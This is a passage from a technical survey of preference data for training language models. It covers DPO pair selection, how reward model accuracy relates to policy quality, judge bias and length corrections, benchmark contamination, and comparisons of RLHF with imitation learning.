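The pairs from small Qwen models therefore worked as well as the expensive originals. Some of the improvement may still come from learning from a better model, because Qwen 2.5 3B is much stronger than Tülu at competition math (63.1% against 31.2%). The Llama pairs provide cleaner evidence, because Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than Tülu at grade-school math (75.7% against 76.0%), but training on its responses still raised Tülu's accuracy to 81.5%.

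A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain how a model can overtake its examples. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

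where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose that responses either cite a source or don't, and that 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones do. If the starting model cites a source 70% of the time, imitating the chosen responses would lower this to 60%. Under the formula, DPO raises it to 84% when $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, the figure is over 99.9%.

DPO therefore exaggerates the difference between chosen and rejected responses. This helps if more of the difference is always better, but it can also produce a response with 81 headings. DPO also exaggerates accidental differences, such as a habit of one of the models that wrote the responses.

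Geng and colleagues add a proof for a much simpler model, a linear classifier (the student) that learns from the labels of two other classifiers (the teachers). If one teacher is more accurate than the other, the difference between them points partly in the right direction, even if both are weaker than the student. The teachers' errors add noise, but in high dimensions this noise is usually unrelated to the student's errors. Training therefore improves the student if it stops before the student fits the noise.

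The two sides' experimental results conflict less than their conclusions do. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The quality of the chosen responses mattered when it was below Tülu's own level but made little difference above it. Results improved as the margin between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. In the other two studies, some of the poor chosen responses may have been below Tülu's level, and many of the margins may already have been wide enough.

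The choice of benchmark probably matters too. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10.7 points, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on grade-school math and 0.9 points on instructions that a program can check. Geng and colleagues averaged over mostly factual, math and coding tests, where there was less to gain.

Two of the 21 pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and models with 32 or 14 billion parameters, also much stronger than Tülu, wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training. Xiao and colleagues also got their worst results when the rejected responses were far better than the model's usual ones. It therefore seems unwise to reject such responses, even when the chosen ones are better still.

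### Rejecting the model's own responses

*AIR* found that pairing a response from the trained model with one from another model worked best. The average score was 1.4 points higher than with only other models' responses and 2.6 points higher than with only the trained model's responses. In these mixed pairs, either response could be the preferred one. The researchers then tested pairs in which the preferred response always came from the same source.

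| Chosen response | Rejected response | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either | Either | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Model's own | Outside | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Outside | Model's own | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

Always choosing the outside response and rejecting the model's own left the model slightly worse than before training. Its score fell five points on LiveBench but hardly changed on the two chat tests, although *AIR* describes the result as a catastrophic collapse. The researchers suspect that the model learned to reduce the loss by avoiding its own style, without learning what makes a response good. When its own responses are always chosen, it can also reduce the loss by favoring its own style, which may be why that version also did worse than the mixture.

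However, two other studies used the arrangement at the bottom of the table and reported large gains. One is *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, in which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and took 50,000 prompts and chosen answers from its own SFT data. After each round, the newly trained model generated new rejected answers. Its average on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78, while further SFT on the same data either did not help or made the model worse.

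*What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the same starting model as *AIR*. The chosen responses came from the best tier and stayed fixed, while the model being trained kept generating new responses to reject. With UltraFeedback prompts, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses, without any rejected ones, gave 35.8%. The two versions also scored within a point of each other on four other tests, so nearly all of the gain came from imitation.

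The mathematics predicts this, much as Swamy and colleagues found for a variant of SPIN. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

where the weight $w$ is one half at the start of training and stays near that value if $\beta$ is small. The first term is the update for imitating the chosen response. If the rejected response is a fresh sample from the policy, the second term averages to zero when the weight is constant, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one:

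$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

Only the imitation is left, apart from a small term that holds the policy near its starting point.

In *AIR*, the second term doesn't cancel because the rejected responses came from the starting model, and the policy moved away from that model during training. The researchers also picked low-scoring responses, so these weren't typical samples even at the start. Training could therefore keep making the model's old style less likely long after doing so had stopped being useful.

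That might explain why the results differ, but the source of the chosen responses could also matter. SPIN's chosen responses came from data the model had already learned to imitate, so they were probably closer to its own writing than the outside responses in *AIR*. None of the three studies separates these explanations. In a stored dataset, it is safer for the chosen responses to include both the model's own and outside ones.

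Including even a small share of the model's own responses in the dataset can improve the trained model. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

### Combining the choices in a small dataset

To see whether the gains add up, the researchers behind *AIR* introduced their choices one after another, always with 14,000 pairs.

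| Dataset | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| Responses scored two at a time, no other selection | 40.37 |
| Responses scored one at a time | 42.15 |
| Margins of 2 or 3 | 42.60 |
| Higher-scoring responses | 43.96 |
| Model's own responses paired with outside ones | 44.61 |
| Prompts with low score variance | 45.68 |

The total gain of 5.3 points is nearly as large as the 6.3 points that DPO on the first dataset added to the starting model. Most of the gain came from the tests scored by an AI judge, MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard, where scores rose by about 7 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. Scores rose by 2.3 points on LiveBench and 1.6 on the Eurus suite. The smaller steps, such as the 0.45 points for margins, could be chance, since *AIR* reports no repeated training runs. The order of the steps also matters, because each step measures only what a choice adds to the earlier ones.

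Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, discarded much more data. They sampled 54,236 responses from Mistral 7B Instruct and had three copies of Qwen3 8B score each one from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from every score. The researchers kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, or as a bad one if all three were at most 4, provided the scores were also close together. Only 1,871 responses passed, about 3.4%.

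Training used KTO, a relative of DPO that takes single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. After training, the model followed 57.3% of a set of checkable instructions, up from 52.7%, and its MT-Bench score rose from 7.41 to 7.50. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 ordinary pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO. It preferred the KTO model's answers in 50% of cases and the SimPO model's in 27%, with the rest tied. But the KTO model's MT-Bench score for math fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness rating penalized long derivations.

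The strict filter may not explain these gains. Without the fourth copy's deductions, the method kept 2,043 responses and the trained model scored 7.24 on MT-Bench, lower than before training. Dropping about 170 more responses appears to have raised the score by 0.26, more than the 0.19 gained by cutting the dataset from 54,236 responses to 2,043. It's hard to see why removing so few responses would have the larger effect.

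The description of the filter is also puzzling. The researchers required the variance of the three scores to be below 2.5, and say that 4,297 responses passed without this rule. But three scores between 7 and 10, or between 1 and 4, can't have a variance above 2 (or 3 with the sample variance formula). The rule should remove few responses or none, yet it reportedly removed more than half.

When Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the filter kept almost the same share of responses, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. Every other preference dataset and method they tried on this model lowered the score more. A small dataset can compete with larger ones, but this study doesn't show that strict filtering reliably improves a model that is already good.

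### Dependence on the model, the rater and the training method

*AIR*, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and Geng and colleagues' study all used the same Tülu model for their main experiments, so the starting model might explain why their findings agree but not why they differ. Geng and colleagues repeated their main test on OLMo 2, another open model. Pairs from small Qwen models raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while its original preference data raised it to 54.8. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern of good and bad pairings in all four of their models, two built on Llama 3 and two on Mistral. The support for avoiding both very narrow margins and extreme rejected responses is therefore broader than that for any exact margin.

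Changing the rater usually made little difference. When Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B in *AIR*, scoring one response at a time still worked best, as did moderate margins, high scores and mixed pairs. With UltraFeedback's prompts instead of the original ones, scoring one response at a time still led, but by only 0.7 points. Yao and colleagues tried two other raters and two other sets of instructions. These kept 71% to 85% of the same responses, and the trained models' MT-Bench scores all fell between 7.45 and 7.48. Such checks show only that AI raters are interchangeable, and can't reveal a bias they all share.

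The training method matters more. A pair with equal scores may harm a model under DPO but help it when the model only imitates the chosen response. Some other results follow from the form of the DPO loss, which allows both responses to become less probable. Geng and colleagues also got gains from weak pairs with SimPO, but SimPO, like DPO, trains directly on chosen and rejected responses. None of these experiments tests which pairs are best for training the reward model that PPO needs. A pair of excellent responses might be useful for training a reward model, because lowering a response's score doesn't directly train the policy to avoid it.

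## How benchmarks can misjudge a preference dataset

Researchers judge a preference dataset by training a model on it and testing the model. Testing a reward model takes little work, because they only need to count how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Testing a policy takes more work, because the policy has to answer prompts and a judge or a program has to score the answers.

A rater with a higher accuracy score does not always produce better training data. In *AIR*, a rater that scored 84.0 on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, produced better training data than one that scored 94.3. Scoring a policy trained on the dataset can also mislead, because some datasets raise a policy's scores without improving its answers.

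### What reward model accuracy predicts

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder accuracy test and checked what its scores predict. The test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real conversations with chatbots. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A reward model that scores the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The sixth domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

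The researchers first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of math, code, knowledge and chat. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same kind of preference data had raised the average to 60.3. The reward models with the lowest scores on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one. Several of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy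 had, or had learned from prompts unlike those used for PPO. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a reward model gives 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 to the three responses a policy usually writes, and gives very high or very low scores only to responses the policy almost never writes. The order may be perfect, but the policy's samples all get nearly the same reward, so each update changes the policy little.

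Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance $V$, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

A reward model whose scores have a thousandth of the variance therefore has a minimum training time ten times as long. Low variance doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order in which the reward model ranks responses. This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results much better than PPO results.

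To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained reward models for a policy built on Pythia 2.8B. They relabelled UltraFeedback using ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, as a substitute for human preferences. They then replaced some of the dataset's pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on stored pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
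|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |

A benchmark made of stored pairs would rank the first dataset highest and the last one far below it. But reward models that were accurate on stored pairs and inaccurate on the policy's responses were poor at training policies and tended to cause over-optimization.

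The researchers added a sixth reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with the less accurate models. Across the six models, the policy's true improvement after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored pairs. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical, because there were only six models and one was built to show that accuracy alone isn't enough. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, since a policy trained with an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse.

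Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some reward model mistakes can help training. In their simplified setting, the push that training gives a response is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy first settles on the mediocre response and may take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy would move straight to the best one.

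Shang and colleagues therefore propose a less strict accuracy measure. It doesn't count a ranking mistake if the rejected responses all score below the average of the policy's own responses, because training will usually make such responses rarer anyway. They trained four small policies on UltraFeedback prompts with 13 reward models, three times each. The new measure usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with it was still below 0.4.

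A reward model can also pick the better response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before naming the better response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On the HelpSteer3 pairs that each model labelled correctly, RRM-32B's explanations missed the real reason 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B's. A typical mistake is to praise a response's bullet points when the response was better because it was kinder.

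Across all seven reward models, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of pairs with both a correct label and a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. RRM-32B seems to account for most of this difference. For the other six models, the correlations calculated from the published averages are about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was a fair guide among similar reward models but failed for RRM-32B, which relied most on superficial cues.

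### When the judge is related to the rater

Chat benchmarks usually use an AI model to judge answers. If the same model labelled the training pairs, the policy may have learned to produce answers that model rates highly, and its score will then rise even if human raters and other AI judges don't find its answers any better.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect, starting with models trained to imitate a teacher model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the student, on each teacher's answers. They then compared the students two at a time, with both students' teachers as judges. To calculate a student's leakage score, they took its win rate when its own teacher judged, subtracted its average win rate across the two judges, and expressed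 the difference as a percentage of that average. For example, a student that wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does has an average win rate of 50% and a leakage score of 24%.

The table gives results for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
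|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was about zero for the GPT-4o and Llama students. This doesn't prove that those judges were fair, because two judges with the same bias would also produce a score of zero.

The leakage score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of responses and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The risk grows when the rater also wrote many of the chosen responses and the training method imitates them. All of this applies to Devine's Repeated Ranking experiment, where MT-Bench scores rose but Belebele accuracy mostly fell.

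Much of the leakage comes through the students' writing style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to neutralize their style but keep the content, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, although a small classifier trained to do so could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

Instructions to the judge didn't reduce this bias. Li and colleagues used comparisons labeled by humans to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on output from its own model family than wrongly rejected them. The gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3. The simpler solution is to use an unrelated judge or questions with definite answers, since math questions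 showed the least leakage.

### Length and formatting

Raters and judges can both prefer long, neatly formatted answers even when they are unrelated. If most of a dataset's chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, training may make a policy wordier, and a judge with the same preference will score it higher.

Verbosity can greatly affect scores on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be either concise or detailed and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

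Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function limits the effect of very large length differences. The last term accounts for each prompt's difficulty, $\gamma_x$. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what it would have been if both answers had been equally long.

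With the correction, the same two instructions gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the corrected ranking, which suggests that some of them owed their earlier positions to long responses.

The correction is incomplete. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the estimate is unreliable for a model that gives almost no short answers or almost no long ones, because the regression then has too few of them to compare.

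Arena-Hard offers a similar correction that also accounts for formatting. In the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, Wang and colleagues concluded that training with their 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise Arena-Hard scores mainly by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths were much more stable and the corrected scores were higher.

### How shortcuts get into the reward model

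Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 70% of a dataset's pairs. A reward model that uses only length can minimize its loss by scoring the longer response $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points higher, and it will rank 70% of the pairs correctly. Length is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being the reason for it. Held-out pairs from the same dataset can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. The shortcut fails once the policy starts to write longer answers that add no content.

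Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a remedy called PRISM. They first measure suspected shortcuts in every response. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores features such as flattery. In simplified form, the reward model's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

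where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ a lot. The reward model must therefore leave a larger gap between responses that the shortcuts can't tell apart. In the second term, $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the scores and feature $j$ across a batch of responses, so the reward model pays a penalty for scores that rise or fall with length or flattery.

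PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B with data from the same project. The scores it gave to responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. It also had the best average in the researchers' comparison on RM-Bench, at 71.0%. But on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, it was right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Several other reward models did better on these pairs, and one reached 53.0%.

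Removing a correlation across many responses evidently doesn't stop style from deciding which response wins in particular pairs. Zero correlation may also be the wrong target, because good answers to some questions need to be longer. One of the features GPT-4o scored for PRISM was helpfulness, which is a legitimate reason to prefer a response.

### Test questions among the training prompts

UltraFeedback's prompts include every question in TruthfulQA. Cui and colleagues advised users to check the dataset against their own test sets before using it. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a discussion on a Hugging Face leaderboard, Nathan Lambert (natolambert) pointed out that Zephyr had been trained on these prompts and had probably gained an unrealistic advantage. The leaderboard's staff asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion when nothing more happened.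 Argilla and the Allen Institute for AI released cleaned versions of the dataset. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo suggested these to the developers of another model as replacements for the original.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on different parts of UltraFeedback and measured its truthfulness.

| Training prompts | Number | Truthfulness |
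|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0 | 56.6 |
| TruthfulQA only | 811 | 55.7 |
| FalseQA only | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| FLAN only | 20,939 | 62.4 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 |

The FLAN prompts raised the score by nearly six points without any TruthfulQA prompts, so overlap can't explain the whole gain. It might still explain part of the remaining seven points. The TruthfulQA prompts didn't help on their own, but 811 pairs may be too few to change a model much. Training on all of UltraFeedback except those 811 prompts would give a clearer answer.

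Other datasets have similar overlaps. Lambert reports that searches for matching runs of eight words also found MATH benchmark problems in NuminaMath and HumanEval coding problems in Evol-CodeAlpaca. For the preference data behind Tülu 3, *SmolTulu* (2024) reports contamination rates of 0.61% for TruthfulQA, 1.24% for AlpacaEval and 2.72% for PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Such searches miss reworded questions and math problems whose numbers have been changed.

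Training data can also overlap with reward model benchmarks. The RewardBench team warned that about 5,000 of the training prompts used in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) might overlap with its benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* removed about 3,000 of its 80,000 pairs and retrained its reward models. The new models scored higher in every category except chat, so an overlap doesn't always inflate a score.

### Better chat scores and worse results elsewhere

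Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on chat prompts, using several reward models. The table shows the results for a reward model that had learned only to predict the correct label.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 77.6 | 73.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 67.6 | 58.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 60.9 | 58.7 |
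| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| IFBench | Checkable instructions | 32.0 | 30.3 |
| WildBench | Chat | 72.8 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Chat | 26.5 | 53.1 |
| MultiChallenge | Longer conversations | 42.9 | 55.0 |
| Average | | 53.9 | 57.6 |

The model's average score rose by 3.7 points even though it got worse on all five tests of math, science, code and following precise instructions. Other reward models caused smaller declines, but all six policies in the study scored below the starting model on AIME 2025.

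A single large gain can dominate an average in the same way. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to choose which responses to compare, tested UltraFeedback's way of choosing pairs with several training methods. With DPO, the average over four tests rose by 3.6 points. With another method, it rose by 18.1 points, but more than three quarters of this came from a 56.8-point jump on AlpacaEval 2. The score for following checkable instructions fell by 4.2 points. Someone who saw only the averages might think the data or the training method had brought a broad improvement.

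### The tests in use in 2026

The eight tests in the table are typical of 2026 studies that start from a recent model. Studies that start from older or smaller models often still use an earlier set of tests. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, tests models on grade-school math, checkable instructions, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and tests reward models on RewardBench 2.

Papers on preference data still use MT-Bench, but it no longer separates similar models well. Chance alone could easily produce a gain as small as the 0.09 points in the 2026 study by Yao and colleagues.

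AlpacaEval 2 still separates small open models, whose win rates often differ by 10 points or more. It is less suitable for the strongest models because its baseline dates from November 2023, so a current frontier model should win almost every comparison, leaving little room to measure progress. Arena-Hard v2 leaves more room to measure progress in a model like Qwen3-8B, which scored 26.5 before training and between 46.6 and 60.2 afterwards, depending on the reward model.

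### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two preference datasets needs most of the following.

- Both runs should start from the same model, and the researchers should repeat the comparison with a second one. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best of four public reward models changed with the policy.
- The datasets should differ only in the feature under test. If the question is which rater is better, both raters should label the same responses to the same prompts.
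- Each dataset should get the same number of attempts at finding good training settings, with separate prompts for choosing the final model.
- Each dataset needs several training runs. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points even before any variation between runs.
- The judge should come from a family that neither labelled the pairs nor wrote many of the responses. It should see each pair of answers in both orders, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.
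- Results should include the average length of the answers and win rates with and without a length correction.
- The same search for test questions should cover both datasets, followed by new training runs without any matches.
- Math, code, factual questions and checkable instructions should have their own scores, outside any average with chat.
- If the dataset is meant for reward models, the accuracy test should include responses from the policy that the reward model will train.

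## Experiments comparing preference training with imitation

To test whether preference training achieves more than imitation, researchers train the same starting model both ways. The result depends heavily on whose answers are imitated. Preference training outperforms imitation much more easily when the imitated answers come from hired contractors than when they come from GPT-4.

### RLHF against its own starting point

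The earliest tests compared a policy trained with reinforcement learning to the SFT model it had started from. Stiennon and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues did it for InstructGPT in 2022. In both cases, human judges preferred the policy that had also trained on preferences. But that policy had learned from more human work, because people had compared responses for it as well as writing example answers. The tests therefore can't show how well the model would have done if people had spent that extra effort writing more answers instead.

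Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, returned to the summarization data with LLaMA 7B and also tested the models on unfamiliar prompts. They trained an SFT model to imitate summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts. To produce the RLHF model, they trained the SFT model further with PPO, using a reward model trained on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons. They also used this reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the SFT model. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries, first for Reddit posts and then for news articles, which were absent from the training data.

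RLHF beat SFT on both kinds of text, and best-of-16 beat RLHF. All three did worse on news articles, by similar amounts. Preference training therefore improved summaries of unfamiliar text, but didn't reduce the drop in quality on that text.

The results were more favourable to RLHF on general instructions. The SFT and RLHF models again lost about the same amount of performance when tested on AlpacaEval instead of familiar prompts, but the RLHF model lost much less on harder prompts with several steps that build on one another. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as prompts get further from the training data, though only one of their tests shows this clearly.

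### A loss of variety

The same experiments found a drawback to RLHF, which made summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect.

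The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty may explain why variety falls. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.05. If two summaries start out equally probable and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes that one $e^{2}$ (about 7.4) times as probable as the other. With a difference of 0.5, the factor is about 22,000, so a small preference for one wording can nearly eliminate another that is almost as good.

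By this reasoning, a stronger KL penalty should restore some variety. When the researchers tried it, quality fell as expected, but the variety of summaries for each post also fell. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real PPO runs evidently don't follow it exactly.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that SFT may be the better choice for tasks such as story writing, where users want varied outputs. Varied outputs also help further training, because a policy improves slowly when its samples all get similar scores.

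### Starling and its starting model

Zhu and colleagues built the chat model Starling-7B from Openchat 3.5 using the Nectar dataset. They report scores for both models, which allows a simple before-and-after comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Openchat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | 88.51% | 91.99% |
| MMLU | 64.3% | 63.9% |

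The chat scores rose and knowledge stayed about the same, as one would expect if preference training mainly changes how a model presents its answers. The MT-Bench gain of 0.28 is small for a test with only 80 questions. The AlpacaEval gain is a little more than twice its standard error. GPT-4 both ranked the responses in Nectar and judged MT-Bench, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's preferences.

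The larger problem is that the table has no row for further imitation. Nectar includes responses by GPT-4, and the researchers could have trained Openchat to copy the best response to each prompt. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell whether Starling improved because it learned from rankings or because GPT-4 was involved at all. (Openchat isn't a pure SFT model either, since its developers used a variant called C-RLFT.)

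### A stronger author for the example answers

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, ran the missing comparison on other models. They had noticed that open chat models were often trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage might look valuable only because it was the first to use GPT-4.

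The experiment used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The prompts stayed the same, but the example answers came from different writers.

- **SFT alone.** The base model imitated answers to all the prompts, written by GPT-3.5 in one version and by GPT-4 in another.
- **SFT and AI feedback.** The base model imitated answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired an answer by the same author with one by the newly trained model. GPT-4 chose the better answer, and the model trained on the pairs with DPO.

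They used only 10% of the prompts for SFT in the second version because the benefit of more SFT data levelled off quickly. They then measured win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge and the same instructions it had received as the rater. Using the same model and instructions for both rating and judging should have helped the models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, adding AI feedback generally raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT alone, with Llama 7B as the main exception. But imitating GPT-4's answers without feedback worked as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the answers both for SFT alone and for SFT followed by feedback, its feedback brought little or no improvement. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude.

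They conclude that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only if the base model is strong enough and the rater is better than the author of the example answers. The second condition weakens the case for datasets like UltraFeedback and Nectar. Having GPT-4 write a response usually costs no more than having it compare several, because it has to read all the responses it compares.

Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO to check that the problem wasn't specific to DPO. Starting from a Mistral model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, PPO raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They attribute PPO's smaller gain partly to limited computing power. The result was again far below what imitating GPT-4 achieved.

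### Why feedback added so little

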